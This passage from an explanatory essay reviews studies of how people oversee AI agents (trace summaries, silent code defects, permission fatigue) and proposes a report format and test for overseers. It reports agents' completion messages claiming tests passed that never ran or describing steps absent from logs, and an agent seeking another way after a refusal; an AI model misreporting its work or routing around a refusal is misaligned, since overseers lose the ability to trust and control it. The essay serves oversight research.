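People who used the specification also accepted every right answer, so they had not just become more suspicious of everything. But the percentages for wrong answers are based on only about 23 judgments per summary, or 9, 12 and 15 recognised errors. Each summary was also used with different tasks, and the specification may have had the easier ones. People turned to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, so some of the specification's advantage may come from extra reading.

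People who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But a sensible plan looks much the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly. The right way to solve the aquarium problem is to find the ticket prices, multiply them by four and subtract the cost of the passes from the total. A flowchart of those steps would look just as good if the agent had guessed one of the prices.

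Seeing the agent's process helped some participants catch errors, because they noticed that a step they expected was missing. Several felt lost when the specification didn't show how the agent had reached its answer. A summary of steps seems to help people notice flaws in the plan more than mistakes in carrying it out.

For the database, a summary of steps might read "checked the disk, tested the new server, confirmed who is on duty, chose tonight", and nothing in it would look wrong. A specification might include the line "No other job needs the database before six: not checked", which would prompt the overseer to check the payment schedule. But this only works if the writer thinks to list that requirement, and an agent that overlooked the salary run could easily leave it out.

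### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the passage or screenshot that supported it, and an icon showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants each judged four pieces of work with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the work was wrong.

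The paper reports the results as *effect sizes*, which express the difference between two averages as a multiple of the usual spread of individual results (the standard deviation). People who correctly found an error took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the effect size is

(229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.67

A correction for small samples reduces this to −0.65. The minus sign means people were faster with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

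| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken when people found an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

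With only 12 participants, the intervals are wide. The interval for speed includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes it. Across all judgments, the new display saved about 12 seconds.

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy did not come from catching more errors. They made 48 judgments with each display and got 37 right with the new one, compared with 35 with the ordinary trace. The published breakdown implies that the two extra correct judgments were of right answers, because people wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

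With the new display, people's confidence may have become a worse guide to whether the answers they accepted were right. With the ordinary trace, they were 1.4 points more confident in the right answers they accepted than in the wrong ones. With the new display, they were 0.1 points more confident in the wrong ones. An overseer who rechecked the approvals they felt least sure of would have found some of the mistakes with the ordinary trace, but probably few with the new display.

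Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements misled participants. They made the display by hand, following the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met also got a check mark. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which an overseer with two minutes couldn't do. This may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

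Nine of the 12 participants checked parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and they sometimes missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. An overseer has the same problem with a report that leaves out the salary run.

### When the work passes its tests

People who can inspect the work itself also miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the required tests in two others. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, a fault that the tests did not detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

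Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
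| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these stages. Almost everyone did some extra checking, but it was often too general to help, such as rerunning the example they already had or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

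Similarly, an overseer who asks the agent whether everything is ready for the move will probably get a yes. Asking what else uses the database before six is just as quick and would reveal the salary run, but the overseer has to think of the question.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect as on tasks where they missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

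A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

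### What agents' own summaries leave out

Many users rely on the message an agent writes when it finishes, without reading the trace or the code. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with automatic logs of what the agent did in 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical message made four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

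They also gave each message to a language model and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken. The reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match with the log. Messages were about equally incomplete whether or not the developer later changed the agent's code (the difference was 1.6 percentage points), so reviewers can't treat an incomplete message as a sign that something went wrong.

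A message can reasonably leave out ten actions in eleven, since covering every action would make it as long as the log, and most of the 59 are probably routine. A message that misdescribes what the agent did is more worrying. According to one message, all tests passed, but in the log the agent only searched through the test files and never ran them. Another message described sending changes to a shared copy of the code, a step that isn't in the log.

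Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such false claims are. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model's verdicts matched the manual ones only 56% of the time and were much more lenient, so they drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts.

Their other finding concerns sessions in which the agent departed from its plan. They sorted planned, executed and reported steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Then they measured how much of the reported sequence appeared, in the same order, in the plan and in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. If its message describes all three steps, the plan contains 3/3 of the message and the log contains 2/3:

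3/3 − 2/3 = +0.33

A positive number means the message is closer to the plan than to what happened. The median across all sessions was zero. It was negative where agents had followed their plans and rose as agents departed further from them. The measure is coarse because each message has only about four claims, and it compares types of action, not their content.

If the pattern holds, an agent's plan is a less reliable shortcut for reviewing its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. A reviewer who compares the final message with the plan would tend to find a match, even in sessions where the agent did something else.

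### Approving one request after another

Overseers also have to approve single actions while an agent works, and most of these requests are harmless. To test how well people spot a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the figures to support its switch to automated checks, so it had an interest in the result.

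According to the same article, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved everything in advance in 80 of these reports, and the request gave too little information to judge in 31, with some reports in both groups. One such request was to run a script with an ordinary name, without showing what the script would do.

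People may routinely approve an agent's actions without trusting it. Salerno and colleagues attribute some of this approval to fatigue, habit and pressure to deliver. One person they interviewed had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another way to do the same thing. Experienced users may also be changing how they supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

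People do better when bad requests are common and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action separately blocked 60% of those seven, taking about eight seconds per decision. They let the assistant phone the airport 88% of the time, read private messages 35% and announce the trip publicly 21%. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user might welcome a phone call they hadn't requested.

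Another group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing whether to allow it, never allow it, or be asked. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. They blocked only 40% of the seven excessive actions, yet felt just as much in control. Setting the rules may have made them feel already protected, but Yan did not test this, and some participants in the rules group were not randomly assigned.

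### The same facts in a different order

None of these studies separates how much a reviewer sees from how the material is arranged. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

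Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first group saw a brief description of the action, and the second also saw its exact details. The third group saw all of this plus the user's original instruction and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged around the action's consequence. For example, a sentence above the buttons said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and the supporting log entries were highlighted. The sentence did not call this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the instruction.

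| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped a good deal in this study, but the logs were short. The longest task had 12 steps, and a person could read a log in 39 seconds. The typical coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection had 59 actions, so this result need not conflict with the finding that full traces overwhelm people.

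Arranging the same facts by consequence may have helped further. Reviewers approved 29 unsafe requests out of 120 instead of 39, and were slightly faster. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so there may have been no benefit. Similarly, when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries, people caught more errors with a list of what had to be true than with a chart of steps. Neither result is conclusive alone, and the redesigned trace display did not help people catch more errors. Together, the two results suggest that an overseer with little time gains more from a statement of what must be true, or of what will happen, than from a condensed history.

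For the database, such a statement might be "If tonight's move fails, salaries may go out late, because nobody has tested the backup." It connects facts that would be far apart in a trace. It could also be wrong, but Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers only accurate statements. In a separate test, the program that produces the evidence for these statements correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the arrangement made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

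Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers alert. An overseer who sees one bad proposal a month is more like Anthropic's testers, who caught about one in seven dangerous commands.

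## Laying out a report and testing it on overseers

Nobody appears to have tested a complete format for decision reports, but the experiments on selection, memory, contrast and confidence suggest how to order one. Every part of the format has drawbacks, and some parts have better evidence than others.

### The parts of the report, in order

The first line gives the decision, the foil and the margin, for example "Move the database tonight rather than on Saturday, by 9.5 points to 9." An overseer who reads only that line still knows that the choice is close. The drawbacks are that overseers see the agent's conclusion before forming their own view, and that the points look more exact than they are. A company could have the agent score the reasons ten times and print how often moving the database tonight came out ahead. If it did so only six times, "too close to call" would be a more accurate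 first line. Repeated scoring only tests whether the scores are stable, though, because the agent can make the same mistake each time.

The few largest reasons come next, each with its evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents. Teams answered each question themselves before seeing the agents' suggestions. They gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. The researchers didn't vary the explanations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference. Still, an overseer can look up "14 disk errors since Monday", unlike "the disk is in poor health". The main danger in this part is that the largest reasons may all favour the same option, as they do for the database.

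The third part gives the combined weight of the remaining reasons and the option they favour. This restores the true margin between the options, but an overseer can't check a total on its own. The third part should therefore also name the remaining reason with the greatest potential for harm, which in the database example is the salary run.

Then comes the probability that the whole account is true. Suppose the disk is failing with a probability of 80%, the engineer is away at the weekend with a probability of 99%, and a third fact is true with a probability of 95%. If these are independent, the probability that all three are true is

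0.80 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.75

Few readers would work this out, and Lombrozo's students chose the improbable explanation much less often when they had the combined figure. But the figure depends on the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong. One of the trivia agents was 90% confident that a clue described Willy Wonka, when the answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues found that when teams relied on the agents' stated confidence to revise an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Before showing an agent's probabilities to overseers, a company should compare its past probabilities with what happened. The 75% is also only the chance that the reasons are true, and tonight could be the wrong choice even if they are.

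The fifth part lists the assumptions and whether anyone has checked them. In the small study of Magentic-UI, people recognised the largest number of wrong answers with a summary of this kind. Pu and colleagues tested a similar side panel with 16 people, listing decisions an agent had made without instructions. The panel helped people notice gaps in their own requests, but it also raised their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each item related to the task. Items about steps far ahead were the hardest, so a report should list only the assumptions that this decision depends on.

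Asking readers to find the assumptions themselves has weaker support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to identify what the AI had assumed, some had to imagine a key step failing, some did both and some did neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with those who imagined a failure, not with those who did neither.

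In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions instead lowered the odds of an accurate verdict, to 0.45 times the odds with neither exercise. If half the verdicts were accurate with neither exercise, 31% would be accurate when people looked for assumptions. The study leaves it unclear whether looking for assumptions helps or harms accuracy.

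The last part links to the details. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found in five studies with 731 people that overreliance depends on how much effort checking takes and how much being right is rewarded. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A link to the 14 disk errors might meet that condition, but a link to the whole log probably wouldn't. Many overseers won't open either link, since most participants in the study by Kim and colleagues never opened a source.

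Some evidence also supports keeping the full trace behind a link. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten law-school reasoning problems with an AI that got half of them right. People who saw only the AI's answers solved 6.18 problems on average, while people who saw the full trace before each answer solved 5.46. The two groups used different models, so the length of the trace may not explain the whole difference.

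### Two reports on the same decision

The database example needs a third reason for moving tonight, so suppose that the old server's support contract ends on Friday. A report with only the three largest reasons might read:

> I propose moving the payment database to the new server tonight. The old server's disk is failing. The engineer who knows the database best is on duty tonight and away at the weekend. The old server's support contract ends on Friday.

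A report that follows the procedure might read:

> I recommend moving the payment database tonight rather than on Saturday, but the choice is very close, at 9.5 points to 9. Three reasons favour tonight: the old disk is failing, with 14 errors since Monday (4 points); the engineer who knows the database best is away at the weekend (3); and the old server's support contract ends on Friday (2.5). Six smaller reasons, worth 9 points together, favour Saturday. They include the salary payments, which start at six tomorrow morning. The chance that all three reasons for tonight are true is about 75%. The disk is the least certain, because a loose cable could cause the same errors. I'm assuming that we can undo a failed move before six (not tested) and that nothing else needs the database tonight (not checked). The details are in the error log, the payment schedule, the duty roster and the list of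 all nine reasons.

The second report is about three times as long, but most people could read it in well under a minute. It gives the overseer a reason to ask whether a loose cable is causing the errors, and leaves time to do so. If a loose cable is the cause, the disk's 4 points disappear and Saturday wins by 9 to 5.5. An overseer with only the first report has no reason to suspect that a loose cable could reverse the decision.

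The overseer can also see that salaries depend on undoing a failed move in time, and that nobody has tested whether this is possible. A cautious overseer might refuse for that reason alone, regardless of the points. The second report still omits anything the agent never considered, such as a tax filing due at midnight. But the line "nothing else needs the database tonight (not checked)" might remind an overseer of the filing if they already know about it.

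### Aids to careful reading

Companies can also change how overseers read a report. The least intrusive way is to group the reasons, for example into the risks of waiting and the risks of moving tonight.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on grouping. In the study, 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems. Some saw ordinary text. Others saw the same reasoning split into steps beside a summary of the problem, with the steps shown as highlighted text, lines of code or a diagram. Students identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 85.2% with the diagram. They were also slightly faster with the diagram (57.9 seconds against 64.7), but the difference wasn't significant.

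Students' accuracy in judging whether each solution was right also rose, from 73.5% to 85.6%. But nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%. The diagram also had colours, a summary and playback buttons, so the improvement may not be due to grouping.

A stronger aid is to have overseers decide before they see the agent's view. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are interruptions meant to make people think before they accept an answer. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In one design, people answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the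 suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist bad suggestions, but they still did much worse on those cases than people without an AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have done some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that people then found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations alone and 67% with forcing:

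(56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72

(57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones. Across all the designs with an AI, people who liked the system less tended to do better when it was wrong.

Later tests of having people judge before they see the AI's answer have been less encouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with an AI. Doctors who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. Judging first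 took 688 seconds per case against 631, which was also not significant. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the trial provides little evidence about how doctors handle bad advice.

In the trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it. If an overseer records a view first, the agent shouldn't see that view until it has finished the report.

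Committing to an answer can also make people stick to it. The trivia teams always answered first, and they gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two agents agreed with it, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. In another experiment, which *AI Watchdog* cites, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

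Judging first would use up much of an overseer's two minutes, because they would have to read the facts without the agent's conclusion and then read the report. Judging first makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, which may include the one about the payment database.

Another option is to divide the considerations among several reviewers. Someone in payroll could check the salary run while an engineer checks the disk. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes this for tasks that no single expert can judge. Each specialist says only whether the option in their own field is wrong, and a statistical method combines the answers. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) splits the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects and has people review the ones where the AI is least certain.

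In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people given AI recommendations checked court cases one legal requirement at a time and caught most of the AI's mistakes. None of these papers appears to compare reviewing a report in parts with reviewing the same report as a whole.

The main risk of dividing a report is that each reviewer approves their own part and nobody judges the whole. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI error-finder that examines the full solution to find flaws in the overall argument, and its parts to focus on single claims. A divided database report would also need somebody to judge the margin.

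Two people could instead read the whole report independently, with either able to stop the move. If each catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of good decisions, and their mistakes are independent, then together they

catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% of errors

reject 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of good decisions

This takes twice as much staff time, and the 64% is optimistic because both people will probably miss anything the report omits.

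### A test with planted mistakes

A company can test a report format on its own overseers before relying on it. The testers choose realistic decisions, some of them wrong, and write four reports on each, giving one, three, five and nine reasons. They randomly assign each overseer to one length and allow two minutes per report. Another group should get reports that follow the full procedure.

Another group should get only the underlying records, without a report or recommendation. In the meal experiment, the rise from 8% to 27% would have looked like a success if the researchers hadn't also found that people without an AI scored 49%. This group also helps distinguish relying on the AI from agreeing with it. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when a person's first judgment matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

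The planted mistakes should include false facts, missing considerations, and decisions in which many small reasons outweigh the large ones. A false claim about the disk could appear in reports of all four lengths, but an error in the smallest reason would appear only in the longest. Testers should also keep the reports' word counts similar where they can, or add a wordier version of the three-reason report. Otherwise they won't know whether extra reasons or extra words changed the results.

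The overseers in the test should be people who do the job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Students would therefore be poor substitutes for experts, but experts also need testing because wrong suggestions mislead them too.

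Testers have to choose how many decisions to make wrong, trading realism against the size of the test. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told an AI reviewer how common errors were. It switched from checking none of a draft to checking all of it at an error rate of about 4.5%, above which its instructions made checking everything worthwhile. People may react less sharply, but a test in which half the decisions are wrong will probably make them more careful than usual. A realistic rate makes the test much larger. To collect 97 judgments of wrong decisions, testers need 194 judgments in all if half the decisions are wrong, and 1,940 if 5% are.

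The test needs four main measures:

| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong decisions rejected | Whether overseers catch errors |
| Share of right decisions rejected | Whether they have only become more suspicious |
| Time per report | Whether the format suits the job |
| Confidence when the overseer's judgment is wrong | Whether a second check of doubtful cases would find the mistakes |

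The first two correspond to overreliance and under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice. Testers need both because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all correct advice.

### How many overseers the test needs

Suppose that overseers catch 60% of errors with one format and 40% with another, and that each person judges one wrong decision. Testers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. These standards correspond to the multipliers 0.84 and 1.96. The average of the two rates is 0.5, so the number of people needed in each group is

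(1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6))² / (0.6 − 0.4)²

= (1.386 + 0.582)² / 0.04 = 97

Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 390 per group. Comparing all four lengths with one another means making six comparisons, each of which could give a false positive. A standard correction raises the 97 per group to about 150.

Few companies have that many overseers, but each one can judge several decisions. Eight judgments by one person are worth less than eight by different people, because a careless person tends to be careless every time. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the number needed per group is

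97 × (1 + 7 × 0.1) / 8 = 21

At a correlation of 0.3 it is 38. Each person would judge eight wrong decisions and perhaps eight right ones, which takes 32 minutes at two minutes per decision. The test would also need varied decisions, since some errors are much easier to find than others.

### How failure shows

Before the test, the company should write down which results would count as failure. The invented figures below compare an old report's results with three possible results for a new one.

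| | Old report | New report works | New report only pleases | New report only alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Right decisions rejected | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Confidence when wrong | 75% | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

In the third column of figures, overseers like the report more and feel surer, but they catch no more errors. Fernandes and colleagues found a similar result. A third group in their study saw a short summary of the AI's reasoning with each answer, and its average trust was 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for people who saw only answers. But the summary group solved 6.11 problems on average, compared with 6.18 for the answer-only group. The researchers had predicted that summaries would help people solve more problems and judge their own performance better, but summaries did neither. People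 with summaries thought they had solved 8.07 problems on average, compared with 7.92 for people without them.

Fernandes and colleagues also calculated the *Brier score*, which combines overconfidence and discrimination in one number. Each judgment's score is the squared gap between the person's confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At 90% confidence, a wrong judgment scores 0.9² = 0.81 and a right one scores 0.1² = 0.01. Lower averages are better. A person who always answered "50%" would score 0.25. All three groups did worse than that on average, with scores from 0.289 for answers alone to 0.342 for full traces.

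In the last column, the new report makes overseers reject more proposals, both right and wrong. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, overseers catch 20 more errors but also reject 180 more good proposals. A company could get the same effect by telling overseers to be stricter.

Approval rates can't replace this test, even though a company can collect them every day at almost no cost. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time. An overseer who approves everything unread has a 100% approval rate and is right 95% of the time, but catches no errors. Nobody can tell from the approval rate whether the agent is good or the overseers are careless.

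Asking overseers how much they like or trust the reports doesn't solve the problem. In the 2021 meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions when picking the ingredient, but not significantly more of its right ones. A company that picks the report its overseers trust most might therefore pick the one that leads them to approve the most mistakes.
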